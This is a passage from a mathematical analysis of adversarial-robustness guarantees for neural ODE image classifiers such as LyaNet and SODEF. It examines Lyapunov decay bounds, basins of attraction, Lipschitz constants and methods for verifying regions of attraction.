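V(z(t)) ≤ V(z(0)) · e^(-κt).

The point-wise loss is continuous and never negative, so if its average is zero, it is zero all along each trajectory. Then dV/dt ≤ -κV at every moment, so e^(κt) · V(z(t)) never increases and stays at or below its initial value, V(z(0)). Dividing by e^(κt) gives the result, V(z(t)) ≤ e^(-κt) · V(z(0)).

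If the state entries are the class scores, all ten classes are equally likely at z = 0 and the initial loss is log 10, or 2.30. With κ = 5, the final loss is then at most 0.0155, which gives the correct class a probability of at least 98.5%. With κ = 1, the final loss can be as high as 0.85, which is above log 2, so the theorem does not guarantee a correct classification. That guarantee requires a κ of about 1.2 for ten classes and 1.9 for a hundred. The CIFAR-100 network with the lowest error in the test above had κ = 1, so the theorem's guarantee cannot explain its accuracy.

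The theorem also states that the decay condition holds at all states, but this does not follow from its assumption. The Lyapunov loss averages only over states on the trajectories of the training images, so it gives no information about other states. This gap is harmless for clean training images, because only their own trajectories matter, but it becomes important when an attack pushes the state off the clean trajectory.

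Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues call Theorem 2 essentially a consistency result and leave generalisation to new images as future work. The decay condition clearly fails for some new images. The Monte Carlo LyaNet misclassified 17.2% of clean CIFAR-10 test images and 41.1% of clean CIFAR-100 test images. A misclassified image has a final loss of at least log 2 (about 0.69), but at κ = 5 the bound would allow at most 0.0155 on CIFAR-10 and 0.031 on CIFAR-100. On other images, the training appears to work as intended. On 512 correctly classified CIFAR-100 test images, the loss fell much faster with time than in networks trained only on the final loss, so stopping early hurts a LyaNet less. This sample excludes the misclassified images, where the decay condition fails.

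### An attractor that is a region

To connect the decay of V with convergence to an equilibrium, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues need V to be comparable to a distance. In Lemma 1, they state that there are a state z* and positive constants a and b such that a‖z - z*‖ ≤ V(z) ≤ b‖z - z*‖ for every z.

Plain cross-entropy cannot satisfy this, because it reaches zero only at infinity. LyaNet therefore uses a truncated version, max{0, cross-entropy - γ}, with a tiny γ. This loss is zero wherever cross-entropy is at most γ. At any state in this region other than z*, V is zero but the distance to z* is not, so the lower half of the inequality fails and the lemma is wrong as stated. In the thesis, Jimenez Rodriguez repairs the lemma by measuring the distance to the region of zero loss instead of to z*. The state is then attracted to this region, and the flow inside it is unconstrained.

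Even the repaired lemma assumes that the state space contains some states of zero truncated loss. With the published settings, the sampled cube contains none. If γ is the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, as the paper's choice of machine precision suggests, the correct class must lead by about 18 before the truncated loss vanishes. In the cube for κ = 5 and ten classes, the largest possible lead is 7.2. The loss is lowest at a corner of the cube, and the decay condition requires V to fall there too, so the flow must leave the cube at that point.

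None of this affects Theorem 2, because its proof uses only V and does not depend on a distance or an equilibrium. The bound on V holds for as long as its differential inequality does, and the network stops at time 1, so LyaNet's guarantee is best read as a statement about how far the loss has fallen by then.

### How much of a perturbation the decay can absorb

Theorem 3 turns the decay into a robustness guarantee. Suppose that the attacker replaces the image x with x + e, where no pixel value changes by more than ε. The state now follows f(z, x + e, t). Let L be a constant such that, at any state and time, changing the image by ε changes the rate dV/dt by at most Lε. The proof takes L to be the product of the Lipschitz constant of V and that of f with respect to the image. If the decay condition holds for the clean image x at the states that the attacked trajectory visits, then along that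 trajectory

dV/dt ≤ -κV + Lε.

The flow removes loss at rate κV while the attack adds at most Lε. To see where this leads, multiply both sides by e^(κt). The inequality then says that e^(κt) · V grows at a rate of at most Lε · e^(κt). Integrating from time 0 to time 1 gives

V(z(1)) ≤ e^(-κ) · V(z(0)) + (Lε/κ) · (1 - e^(-κ)).

This is a special case of the comparison lemma, which says that a quantity obeying a differential inequality stays below the solution of the corresponding equation. Let δ be a number that is at least e^(-κ) · V(z(0)), so that it bounds the final loss of the clean image. The attacked image still gets the right class if the whole right-hand side is at most log 2, that is, if

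δ ≤ log 2 - (Lε/κ) · (1 - e^(-κ)).

The theorem allows the starting state to depend on the image, but its proof uses the clean image's initial loss for the attacked image too. This is correct for LyaNet as trained, because both images start from 0. For a network with a feature extractor in front, the bound would need an extra term for how far the attack shifts the starting state.

The same calculation covers imperfect training, a case that Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues leave open. If the decay condition is violated by at most v at every relevant state, v is added to Lε in the inequality. For κ = 5 and ten classes that start with equal probabilities, the prediction is guaranteed to be correct as long as v + Lε is at most 3.4, so a larger training error leaves less room for an attack. On each clean CIFAR-10 test image that LyaNet misclassified, the violation must therefore have reached at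 least 3.4 somewhere along the trajectory.

### How large may L be?

For the common budget ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.1, the theorem limits L to about 30 when κ = 1 and about 189 when κ = 10. However, δ must be at least e^(-κ) times the initial loss. If the ten classes are equally likely at the start, δ = 0.1 therefore requires κ to be at least 3.1. The table gives the limits on L for both δ = 0.1 and the smallest δ allowed by the definition.

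| κ | Smallest δ for ten classes | Largest L if δ = 0.1 | Largest L at the smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 30, but δ = 0.1 is out of reach | none, since 0.85 exceeds log 2 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 95 | 109 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 189 | 221 |

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues do not report a measured value of L, so their experiments do not show whether the theorem covers any image at this budget. LyaNet's training also does nothing to keep L small. Huang and colleagues later limited the Lipschitz constant during training, because the guarantee would be vacuous without a limit.

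The limit of 109 also depends on measuring a perturbation by its largest pixel change. The paper calls the choice of norm arbitrary because all norms in a finite-dimensional space are equivalent. This equivalence means that the choice doesn't affect whether a finite L exists, but it can still change the value of L. If we only know f's Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance, the limit at κ = 5 drops from 109 to about 2, because a CIFAR-10 perturbation within this budget can have a Euclidean length of 1.74.

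A large κ is not an easy way to get robustness, because although the permitted L in the table grows almost in proportion to κ, the actual L has to grow as well. Suppose two classes, cat and dog, have equal scores at the starting state, so both losses start at log 2, and a cat image and a dog image are at distance D from each other. The flow must lower the cat loss at a rate of at least κ log 2 for the cat image, and the dog loss at a rate of at least κ log 2 for the dog image. When the scores are equal, lowering the dog loss raises the cat loss just as fast. The rate of change of the cat loss therefore differs by at least 2κ log 2 between the two images, so L is at least 2κ log 2 / D. At the smallest permitted δ, Theorem 3 covers perturbations up to κ log 2 / L, which is at most D/2.

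The κ cancels, so a faster flow does not by itself widen the guarantee beyond this limit. The limit is also the obvious one, because perturbations of more than half the distance between a cat image and a dog image could make the two identical. To get close to the limit, the network has to spread the change from "cat" to "dog" evenly over the distance between the images, which the decay condition does not require.

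### Clean trajectories and attacked ones

The derivation above assumed that the decay condition holds, for the clean image, at the states that the attacked trajectory visits. Zero Lyapunov loss provides it only at the states that the clean trajectory visits. The difference can be fatal, as an example with two classes shows. Let the margin m of the correct class start at 0 and follow

dm/dt = 8 + 10 · (m - 8t) + u(x),

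where u is 0 for the clean image and changes by at most 1 when the image changes by 1. The clean trajectory is m = 8t. It gains margin at a speed of 8, and the decay condition for κ = 5 never asks for more than 6.9 along this path, so the Lyapunov loss is zero. The final loss is about 0.0003. L is at most 1, whereas the theorem would tolerate about 110.

Suppose that an attack within the budget of 8/255 lowers u to -0.01. The margin falls slightly behind 8t, and the term 10 · (m - 8t) enlarges the gap by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, per unit of time. At time 1 the margin is about -14, and the network misclassifies the input with high confidence. Training that evaluates only the clean trajectory cannot detect that nearby trajectories move away from it.

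Unlike path-integral training, Monte Carlo training would detect them, because it samples states regardless of where the clean trajectory goes. This may partly explain why only the Monte Carlo version improved robustness in the paper's tests. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest instead that coarse time steps break the continuous decay condition. Both causes could contribute, but finer time steps would not fix the first.

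So Theorem 3 requires the decay condition to hold for the particular image under attack, on a region that contains every trajectory the attacker can produce. The model was not trained to satisfy the condition for a new test image, so the condition has to carry over from the training images. In the thesis, Jimenez Rodriguez acknowledges that he checked the condition only on sampled points and did not prove that it holds everywhere.

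## What does a basin of attraction guarantee about a perturbed image?

LyaNet's robustness theorem gives an explicit limit on the perturbation, while the stability theory behind SODEF guarantees only that some limit exists. Kang and colleagues state that if the starting state z(0) is an equilibrium and all eigenvalues of the Jacobian J there have negative real part, then there is some δ > 0 such that every state within δ of z(0) converges to z(0) as time goes to infinity.

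This is true in feature space. To extend it to images, we would need to know how large δ is and how far the flow gets by time T. The clean feature would also have to lie in the basin of an equilibrium that the read-out assigns to the right class, and the feature extractor would have to keep the attacked feature in the same basin.

The equation

dz/dt = z - z³

shows what can go wrong at most of these points. It is the earlier toy classifier at twice the speed, with class A at +1, class B at -1 and an unstable equilibrium at 0. A state that starts at z(0) is, at time T, at

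z(T) = z(0) · e^T / √(1 + z(0)² · (e^(2T) - 1)).

With T = 5, trajectories that start at 0.5 and 0.7 end about 0.00004 apart, which is 0.02% of their initial distance. Trajectories that start at +0.01 and -0.01 are initially ten times closer together, but they end at about +0.83 and -0.83.

### A radius of unknown size

Kang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that an exact bound on the perturbation is hard to derive because it depends on the dataset and the trained weights. Instead, they measure accuracy under attacks of increasing strength.

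A lower bound on δ also depends on how quickly the Jacobian changes with position. Suppose the state has a single feature and f has slope -μ at the equilibrium, and this slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. At distance e from the equilibrium, the linear part of f moves the state back at speed μe, and the curvature of f can reduce this speed by at most Me²/2. The state therefore moves back toward the equilibrium from every distance below 2μ/M.

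For z - z³ at the equilibrium +1, μ is 2 and the slope changes at rate 6|z|. The calculation gives a radius of about 0.46, while the true distance to the edge of the basin is 1. With many features, the same argument works if -μ is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, but the eigenvalues of J itself are not enough. SODEF's training loss has no term that limits M, so a trained network may have equilibria that pass the eigenvalue test but have tiny basins.

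### Clean features that are not equilibria

The theorem assumes that z(0) is an equilibrium. Lemma 3 showed that this generally cannot be achieved, so SODEF only trains f to be small at the features. Kang and colleagues plot the eigenvalues of J at z(0) for trained networks. All of SODEF's eigenvalues have negative real part, whereas many of the plain neural ODE's have positive real part. This is evidence that the penalties work, but the eigenvalues are computed at the features, not at equilibria. As the earlier example f(z) = 0.05 · e^(-z) showed, f can be small and still have no equilibrium, even if its slope is negative everywhere.

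The Newton–Kantorovich theorem, which Leonid Kantorovich first stated in 1948, would fill this gap. Newton's method searches for a zero of f by replacing f with its linear approximation and jumping to the zero of that approximation. The theorem uses three numbers:

- B, the norm of the inverse of J at z(0), which is large if J is nearly singular,
- η, the length of the first Newton step from z(0),
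- M, the Lipschitz constant of J in the neighbourhood that the search could reach.

If B · M · η is at most 1/2, an equilibrium exists within a distance of 2η from z(0). For 0.05 · e^(-z), which has no equilibrium, the product is 1, so the condition correctly fails. For z - z³ at a clean feature of 0.95, the first step η is 0.054 long and the product is 0.20. The sharper form of the theorem then places an equilibrium within 0.061 of the feature, and the true distance is 0.05. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At a feature of 0.9, the product is 0.57, so the condition fails even though the equilibrium is only 0.1 away.

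The theorem proves that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is stable. Stability follows from the slope, which is -1.71 at 0.95. M limits its rise over a distance of 0.061 to 0.39, so the slope at the equilibrium is at most -1.3. If the basin contains a ball of radius δ around the equilibrium and the clean feature lies at distance d from it, the attacker can move the feature by any amount less than δ - d and it will stay in the ball. Kang and colleagues do not check any condition of this kind, so their theory does not prove that any particular test image has a stable equilibrium near its features.

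### Stopping at T and reading out a class

Every state in the basin converges to the equilibrium as time goes to infinity, but it can take arbitrarily long to get close. In the example, a state that starts at 0.01 needs a time of about 4.1 to reach 0.5, and a state that starts at 0.001 needs about 6.4. The time grows without bound as the starting state approaches the edge of the basin, so no finite T is enough for the whole basin. For any closed and bounded part of the basin, some finite T is enough. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues avoid this problem in LyaNet by bounding the loss at time 1 directly.

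Stopping early causes no errors if the read-out uses the sign of z(T), because no trajectory crosses 0. It does cause errors if the read-out returns class A only when z(T) is above 0.2. At T = 1, the classifier then assigns every starting state between 0 and 0.075 to class B, although all of these states would converge to A's equilibrium. At T = 5, this range shrinks to between 0 and 0.0014. As T grows, the decision boundary approaches the edge of the basin, and the choice of threshold matters less.

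In SODEF, the penalties shape the flow, but a separate linear layer defines the classes. Luo and colleagues argue that stability conditions of this kind leave the basins misaligned with the decision regions, and that this misalignment directly causes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The toy read-out with its threshold at 0.2 is a mild case that a longer T fixes, but a longer T does not help if an equilibrium lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

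The eigenvalue test cannot detect that either, because neither f nor J contains label information. A stable equilibrium that the read-out labels "dog" can attract a cat's features as strongly as one it labels "cat". Only the cross-entropy term connects equilibria with classes, and only through the training images. On CIFAR-100, Kang and colleagues' SODEF misclassified about 12% of clean test images, and a perfectly stable flow would preserve those wrong labels when the images were perturbed.

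### Every continuous classifier has some radius

Suppose the features of a clean cat image lie well inside the set of states that the model classifies as "cat" at time T. The extractor h is continuous, so a small enough change to the image moves the features only slightly, and they stay inside that set. So there is some positive radius around the image within which no attack succeeds.

An ordinary network with no ODE also has a safe radius around an image if its scores are continuous functions of the image and the right class has strictly the highest score, because a small enough change cannot alter which class scores highest. The same holds for SODEF with f = 0. The existence of a safe radius is therefore not evidence that stability helps. To be useful, a defense must make the radius larger than it would have been without the defense.

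That radius depends on h as much as on the flow, but the stability theorem does not constrain h. In one test, Kang and colleagues attacked SODEF on CIFAR-100 using PGD with a budget of 0.1. SODEF kept 22.4% accuracy when they trained the extractor along with the flow, and 17.3% when they froze all of the extractor except its last layer. The network without an ODE kept 2.4%. They suggest that the frozen extractor does not spread its features widely enough.

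### The ridge between two classes

Near the boundary at 0, the toy flow amplifies perturbations. A very small difference d between two trajectories obeys dd/dt = (1 - 3z²) · d. At z = 0 the factor in brackets stays at 1, so the difference grows by a factor of e^T, or about 148 at T = 5. The gap between trajectories starting at +0.01 and -0.01 grows by a factor of only 83, because both slow down as they approach their equilibria.

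Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, study this amplification in trained networks. They measure it with the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the flow stretches a tiny perturbation over a time T, divided by T. In the toy example it is 1 at the boundary and -2 at each stable equilibrium. They argue that a neural ODE trained to separate two classes creates two regions that trajectories never leave. Between these regions lies what they call a ridge, a set with one dimension fewer than the space, on which the exponent has a local maximum. For a network trained on a standard dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the ridge follows the decision boundary.

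Running the toy flow for longer makes the ridge higher and thinner:

| T | Amplification at 0 | Perturbations grow if the start is within | Final gap between starts of 0.5 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.39 of the boundary | 0.09 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.035 of the boundary | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.0013 of the boundary | 0.000000002 |

The states -1 and +1 do not move, so the flow maps the interval between them onto itself, and the average amplification over that interval is exactly 1 at every T. Strong contraction over most of the interval therefore requires strong stretching over the rest, which is the region near 0.

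De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, describe robustness with a constant C that limits how much the flow can stretch the distance between two states. They call the flow contractive if C is below 1. The distance between two equilibria never changes, so in any number of dimensions, a flow with more than one equilibrium has a C of at least 1 and cannot be contractive on the whole space. De Marinis and colleagues consider some trade-off between stability and accuracy inevitable.

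Kuehn and Wöhrer link large exponents to adversarial vulnerability and train their networks to keep the exponents small. A lower ridge makes the output change more gradually at the boundary. But whether an attack of a given size succeeds depends on the clean input's distance from the boundary, not directly on the ridge's height. In the toy example, a feature of 0.9 has to move by 0.9 to change class whether T is 1 or 10.

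### Why a boundary always remains

No choice of f removes the boundary, however stable the equilibria are. The reason is topological and starts from the fact that every basin of an asymptotically stable equilibrium is open, so each state in it has a small ball around it that also lies in the basin. Both *Estimating the Region of Attraction Using Polynomial Optimization* (2017) and *Regions of Attraction Approximation Using Individual Invariance* (2018) note this property. It holds because every trajectory that starts in the basin eventually comes within δ of the equilibrium. Any trajectory that starts close enough to the first one is also within δ at that moment, so it converges too.

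Different basins cannot overlap, because a trajectory cannot converge to two different points. A connected space (one in a single piece) cannot be divided into two or more non-empty open sets that don't overlap. So if a flow on feature space has at least two stable equilibria, some states lie in no basin. In the toy example, the only such state is 0.

The same argument applies to images. If a cat image and a truck image have features in different basins, the cat image can be gradually blended into the truck image. Every blend is a valid image, and the features move continuously from the cat's basin to the truck's, so at least one blend has features in neither. Just before the features first leave the cat's basin, a tiny perturbation to the image can push them out. The blend where they first leave is within D/2 of one of the original images, where D is the distance between the two.

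Any continuous classifier that uses at least two classes, not just a neural ODE, has images on which the top scores tie. Even with Lyapunov-stable equilibria, the flow therefore cannot erase every small perturbation of every image.

### Moving the boundary

In the toy flow, z(5) always has the same sign as z(0), so skipping the ODE and applying the sign read-out to z(0) would leave the prediction unchanged for every image, clean or attacked. The flow brings 0.5 and 0.7 almost to the same point, but both were already in class A.

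To make a difference, the flow has to put the boundary somewhere else. Consider

dz/dt = (1 - z²) · (z + 0.3),

which has stable equilibria at -1 and +1, as before, but an unstable one at -0.3. If an attacker pushes a class A feature from 0.9 to -0.1, the flow now carries it back towards +1 and the attack fails. If an attacker pushes a class B feature from -0.9 to -0.2, the flow carries this one towards +1 as well, and the attack succeeds, although the plain sign of z(0) would have given the right answer. Class A has gained 0.3 of room and class B has lost it.

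Such a shift can be worthwhile if attacks move the features of class A further than those of class B, or if the old boundary was needlessly close to class A. SODEF's penalties aren't designed to produce one, though. They apply only at the features of training images, so they don't directly affect where the boundary runs between the classes.

### An extractor that cannot be injective

Kang and colleagues assume that images come from a compact set and that h is continuous and injective, meaning that different images always have different features. They justify this by noting that images lie in a closed and bounded set. That makes the set compact, but it has no bearing on whether h is injective.

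For a full-dimensional set of images, h cannot be, because it reduces the number of dimensions. The TRADES network, for example, turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features. L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem on the invariance of domain, from 1912, applies to continuous injective maps from an open set in m dimensions into m-dimensional space, and guarantees that the image of the set is also open. *The Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics* (2020) derives from it that no continuous injective map goes from a higher-dimensional space into a lower-dimensional one. Applied to h, the argument runs as follows:

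- Suppose that h is injective on some open set of images, and append 2,432 zeros to its 640 features.
- The extended map is continuous and injective, and it goes from 3,072 dimensions to 3,072 dimensions.
- By Brouwer's theorem, its outputs form an open set, so there is a small ball of outputs around each output.
- But the last 2,432 coordinates of every output are zero, so the outputs contain no such ball, which is a contradiction.

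However small the attack budget, there are therefore pairs of different images within that budget of each other that have identical features. This is not bad in itself, because a cat image and a slightly altered copy should ideally have the same features, and a perfectly robust extractor would be far from injective. The repaired construction also showed that SODEF's Theorem 4 can hold without injectivity.

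The assumption might still hold on natural images alone, if they occupy a low-dimensional part of the space of all images. But an attacker can perturb an image so that it falls outside that part. SODEF's constraints and its assumption of separate class regions apply only to natural images, so they do not restrict where h maps any other image.

A two-pixel example shows the consequence. Let the pixel values be centred on zero and let the feature be h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10x₂. All natural images have x₂ = 0, with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 for class A and between -1 and -0.5 for class B. On natural images, h is injective and the classes have separate regions, so both assumptions hold, and the flow dz/dt = z - z³ sends each class to its own equilibrium. An attacker who changes only x₁ must change it by more than 0.7 to move the class A image (0.7, 0) across the boundary. But changing x₂ by only -0.15 gives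 the image the feature -0.8, the same feature as the natural class B image (-0.8, 0).

The attacked A image and the clean B image start from the same state, so under any flow they follow the same trajectory and the classifier must give them the same answer. Making the equilibria more stable only increases the classifier's confidence in that answer.

The theory could exclude such cases by assuming that the classes' regions stay separate for all images within the attacker's budget. The repaired construction would then give a flow that classifies every attacked image correctly. But an ordinary network placed after the extractor could also separate those regions, so the new assumption would already include most of the robustness that the theorem was meant to explain.

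## How large are the basins in feature space and in input space?

The stability guarantee for an image depends on how far its features can move before the flow carries them to a different equilibrium. As the rescaled toy classifier showed, eigenvalues don't contain this information. The equation

dz/dt = -z + a · z²

has equilibria at 0 and at 1/a. The slope of f at 0 is -1 for every a, so the eigenvalue test gives the same answer for a = 1 and a = 100. But the basin of 0 contains only the states below 1/a, which puts its edge at 1 in the first case and at 0.01 in the second. With a = 1, a perturbation of 0.02 shrinks to 0.00014 by T = 5. With a = 100, the same perturbation lands beyond the edge, and the state grows to infinity by time 0.69.

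This is again only a change of units, because w = a · z obeys dw/dt = -w + w² whatever a is. Similarly, if we multiply every feature in SODEF by 10 and adjust f to match, the basins become ten times as wide and every image keeps its predicted class. A radius in feature space therefore means little until we know how far an attack on the image can move the features.

### The largest sublevel set

The usual way to bound a basin from inside is to pick a Lyapunov function V and look for the largest sublevel set on which it still decreases. With V = z², the example gives

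dV/dt = -2z² · (1 - az),

which is negative for all z below 1/a except 0. The largest usable interval runs from -1/a to 1/a. This finds the nearest edge exactly but misses the states below -1/a, which also converge to 0.

With several features, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, start from a quadratic V = dᵀPd, where d is the displacement from the equilibrium, and solve PJ + JᵀP = -Q for the matrix P, given a chosen positive definite Q. The sublevel sets of V are ellipsoids, which may be far from round. For the earlier two-feature flow, whose matrix has rows (-1, 10) and (0, -1), setting Q to the identity matrix gives ellipses about ten times as long as they are wide. An attacker who can choose the direction can push along the short axis, so the distance to the nearest edge matters more for a defense than the volume of the basin.

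In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) find the largest level by bisection. They start with a small level that a local analysis has already certified and a high level that is probably too large, then test the midpoint. If V decreases at every state between the small sublevel set and the midpoint level, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit. Otherwise, it becomes the new upper limit. Rejecting a level can be quick because one state where V increases is enough, but accepting one requires showing that V decreases at every state in the set, which gets harder as the number of dimensions grows.

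Sum-of-squares programming tries to write -dV/dt as a sum of squared polynomials, which cannot be negative. This requires f to be a polynomial, and *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* notes that most neural network activations are not polynomials, so the problem must be reformulated, which makes it larger. Branch-and-bound divides the region into boxes, bounds dV/dt on each one, and subdivides any box whose bound is inconclusive. The table shows how three basic quantities grow, and its last row matches the 640 features of the TRADES network.

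| Features | Matrix rows for a sum of squares of degree 6 | Boxes after halving each side once | Grid points at 10 per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,771 | about 1 million | 10^20 |
| 640 | 44 million | about 5 · 10^192 | 10^640 |

According to Zanotta and colleagues, methods with deterministic guarantees typically fail beyond about 20 dimensions. Better bounds help because fewer boxes need to be divided. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds on second and third derivatives and runs the search on a GPU, which substantially reduces verification time on six test systems. It still calls very high-dimensional systems a fundamental challenge, because the computation required grows rapidly with dimension.

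A test based on SODEF's own constraints takes less computation. If J is diagonally dominant with a negative diagonal at every state in a cube around an equilibrium, the whole cube lies in the basin, because the largest coordinate of the displacement keeps shrinking. Checking this takes one bound per row, or 640 bounds for 640 features. However, the estimate may be much too small. In the one-feature example, the slope is negative only below 1/(2a), so the test gives half the distance to the edge of the basin. For a real network, tight bounds on the entries of J over a large cube are also hard to get. Kang and colleagues evaluated J only at the features, so their eigenvalue plots cannot replace this test.

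### Zubov's equation

Zubov's theorem describes a special Lyapunov function W with a sublevel set that is the entire basin, not just part of it. One way to construct it starts with the total squared distance from the equilibrium along the trajectory. If the equilibrium is at 0 and exponentially stable, this total is

V(z) = ∫ |z(t)|² dt, from time 0 to infinity, with z(0) = z.

It is finite if the trajectory converges to 0 and infinite if it doesn't. Now let W = 1 - e^(-αV) for some α > 0, with W = 1 where V is infinite. Along a trajectory in the basin, W satisfies a form of Zubov's equation,

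dW/dt = -α · |z|² · (1 - W),

and the basin is exactly the set where W is below 1.

For the dynamics -z + a · z² and α = a², the solution is W(z) = 1 - (1 - az) · e^(az) for all z below 1/a. With a = 1, W is 0.18 at the state 0.5 and 0.75 at 0.9, and it reaches 1 at the basin's edge, z = 1. W is 0.80 at -3 and stays below 1 for every negative state, so Zubov's equation recovers the half-line that V = z² missed.

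Most flows have no such formula, so Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network to satisfy the equation at 300,000 random points. The network only approximates W, so the set where its output is below 1 may include states outside the basin. To get a guarantee, they used dReal, a solver that can prove inequalities over a whole region. It had to prove that the network's output decreases along trajectories wherever it is between a low level and a high level, and that every state below the low level lies inside a quadratic sublevel set they had already verified.

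Verification succeeded only up to levels below 1. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system, the highest verified level was 0.898, and the set it defines covered 95.6% of the true basin. On a stiffer version, the highest verified level was 0.640 and the coverage was 85.1%. Sum-of-squares programming covered 94.2% and 70.9% of the same two basins, respectively. If verification stopped at 0.640 in the one-feature example with a = 1, it would certify the states between about -2.2 and 0.85.

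Verifying the two-dimensional systems took between 7 and 56 minutes on a laptop. A 20-dimensional network of Van der Pol oscillators took 7.6 hours to train and 12.9 hours to verify. One 10-dimensional system took only 6 minutes to verify, so dimension isn't the only factor. Liu and colleagues kept their neural networks small, usually with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, so that dReal could verify them.

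In high dimensions, a small network may not be able to represent W unless the system has a special structure. *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for approximating Lyapunov functions* (Grüne, 2020) shows that under a small-gain condition, which limits how strongly the parts of a system influence each other, the number of neurons needed for a fixed accuracy grows only polynomially with the dimension. Diagonal dominance is a similar condition, so a flow that satisfied it over a large region might be easier to analyse than a general one. However, Grüne's result concerns storing the function, and finding and verifying it may still take a lot of computation.

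### Sampling trajectories

We can also choose starting states, run the flow and see where they end up. One run in 640 dimensions takes little compute, since each solver step needs only a few evaluations of f. A random sample gives a good estimate of how often perturbations of a certain kind fail. If 3,000 random perturbations all return to the right equilibrium, we can be about 95% confident, in any number of dimensions, that fewer than one in a thousand such perturbations fail.

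An attacker, however, chooses the direction of the perturbation. Suppose that the edge of the basin is a flat surface at distance 1 from the clean feature, in a space of 640 dimensions. A perturbation of length 1 straight towards the surface reaches it. A random perturbation of length 5 points mostly along the surface, so it typically moves the feature only about 0.2 towards or away from it, and crosses it less than once in a million tries. Someone who estimates the safe radius by random sampling could therefore easily get 5 when the true radius is 1.

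A finite sample can also produce a basin estimate that is too large. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* learns the basin of an existing system from trajectories, and some of the states it places inside the basin do not converge. The paper attributes these errors to the finite number of trajectories. All its test systems were two-dimensional, which makes the space comparatively easy to cover.

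SCORE runs many random walks that drift towards states where dV/dt is large, rather than sampling evenly. It divides the results into blocks and keeps the largest value from each. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima to estimate the maximum of dV/dt over the region. If an upper confidence bound for this maximum is negative, SCORE accepts the sublevel set. Zanotta and colleagues applied the method to a dense system with 500 dimensions at a nominal confidence level of 99.99%.

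That confidence level assumes that the random walks have explored the region well enough. Zanotta and colleagues say that finite runs cannot generally establish this, and they call the result a conditional statistical certificate. Their formulas also imply that the estimate is sensitive to small fitting errors in high dimensions. For an ordinary rounded peak, the fitted distribution has a shape parameter of -2/n, where n is the number of dimensions, and the estimated maximum lies n/2 scale units above the distribution's location parameter. For n = 500, the shape parameter is -0.004 and the estimated maximum is 250 units above the location parameter. If the fit gave -0.008 instead, the estimate would fall to 125 units, so a tiny error in the shape parameter could decide whether the method accepts the set.

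### From features to images

Suppose the classifier keeps the right answer whenever the features move by less than a radius r. If the extractor has Lipschitz constant L, the classifier also keeps the right answer for every image change smaller than r/L.

If, hypothetically, r = 0.5 and L = 50, the guaranteed image radius is 0.01, which is 50 times smaller than the common l2 budget of 0.5. Covering that budget would require a feature radius of 25 or an L of at most 1. The guarantee looks even weaker in the l-infinity norm. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount gives an l2 length about 55 times that amount, so an l2 radius of 0.01 covers an l-infinity budget of only 0.00018, or about 0.05/255.

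The ratio r/L does not depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying all features by 10 multiplies both r and L by 10, so the image radius stays the same. Training can therefore improve the guarantee only by enlarging the basins relative to how much the extractor stretches small image changes, not by scaling up all the features.

For a linear extractor, r/L can be exact. In the earlier two-pixel example, h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10x₂, so L is about 10.05. The feature of the image (0.7, 0) is 0.7 from the boundary, so r/L gives a radius of about 0.07. An attacker who changes the two pixels in the proportion 1 to 10 reaches the boundary at exactly that radius.

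For a deep network, the guarantee may be much too pessimistic, because L has to hold even where the extractor is steepest, which may be far from the image in question. A local constant would be enough, provided it holds throughout the neighbourhood of the image.

Exact Lipschitz constants are also hard to compute. The easiest upper bound is the product of the layers' constants, which grows quickly with depth. If each of 18 layers stretches distances by at most a factor of 1.5, the product is almost 1,500. The true constant could be far smaller, because consecutive layers usually stretch different directions most. An attack gives a lower bound, since L is at least Δ/ε if a change of length ε moves the features by Δ. Kang and colleagues report neither kind of bound for their extractors, so their results do not show how pessimistic the hypothetical value of 50 is.

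### Sensitivity at a single state

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures sensitivity at one starting state instead of over a whole region, and it peaks between two classes. Kuehn and Wöhrer compute it from the product of the Jacobians of all the solver steps, of which their networks took 100, each of length 0.1. In an image classifier, we could also multiply this product by the Jacobian of the extractor, which would give the sensitivity of the final state to tiny changes in that image.

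Such a local measure doesn't give the size of the basin. In the example -z + a · z², the exponent and the eigenvalue at the equilibrium 0 are both -1 for every a. At T = 5, the exponent stays negative over the first 92% of the distance from 0 to the basin's edge, where it reaches +1.

Extrapolating from the sensitivity at 0 can greatly overstate the perturbation an attacker needs. With a = 1 and T = 5, moving the starting state from 0 to 0.993 is enough to bring the final state to 0.5. The flow shrinks a tiny perturbation of the state 0 by a factor of 148, and applying that factor to large perturbations would give a required move of 74. Strong contraction near a clean feature therefore makes the boundary look much further away than it is, and an attacker who relies on the gradient at the clean feature may be misled in the same way.

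A map of the exponent over many starting states is more informative because it shows where the ridge is. Kuehn and Wöhrer draw such maps on a grid covering a square in two dimensions and leave image classification to future work. A full grid is infeasible with 640 features, but we could still compute the exponent along selected lines, such as the line between the features of a clean image and those of an attacked one.

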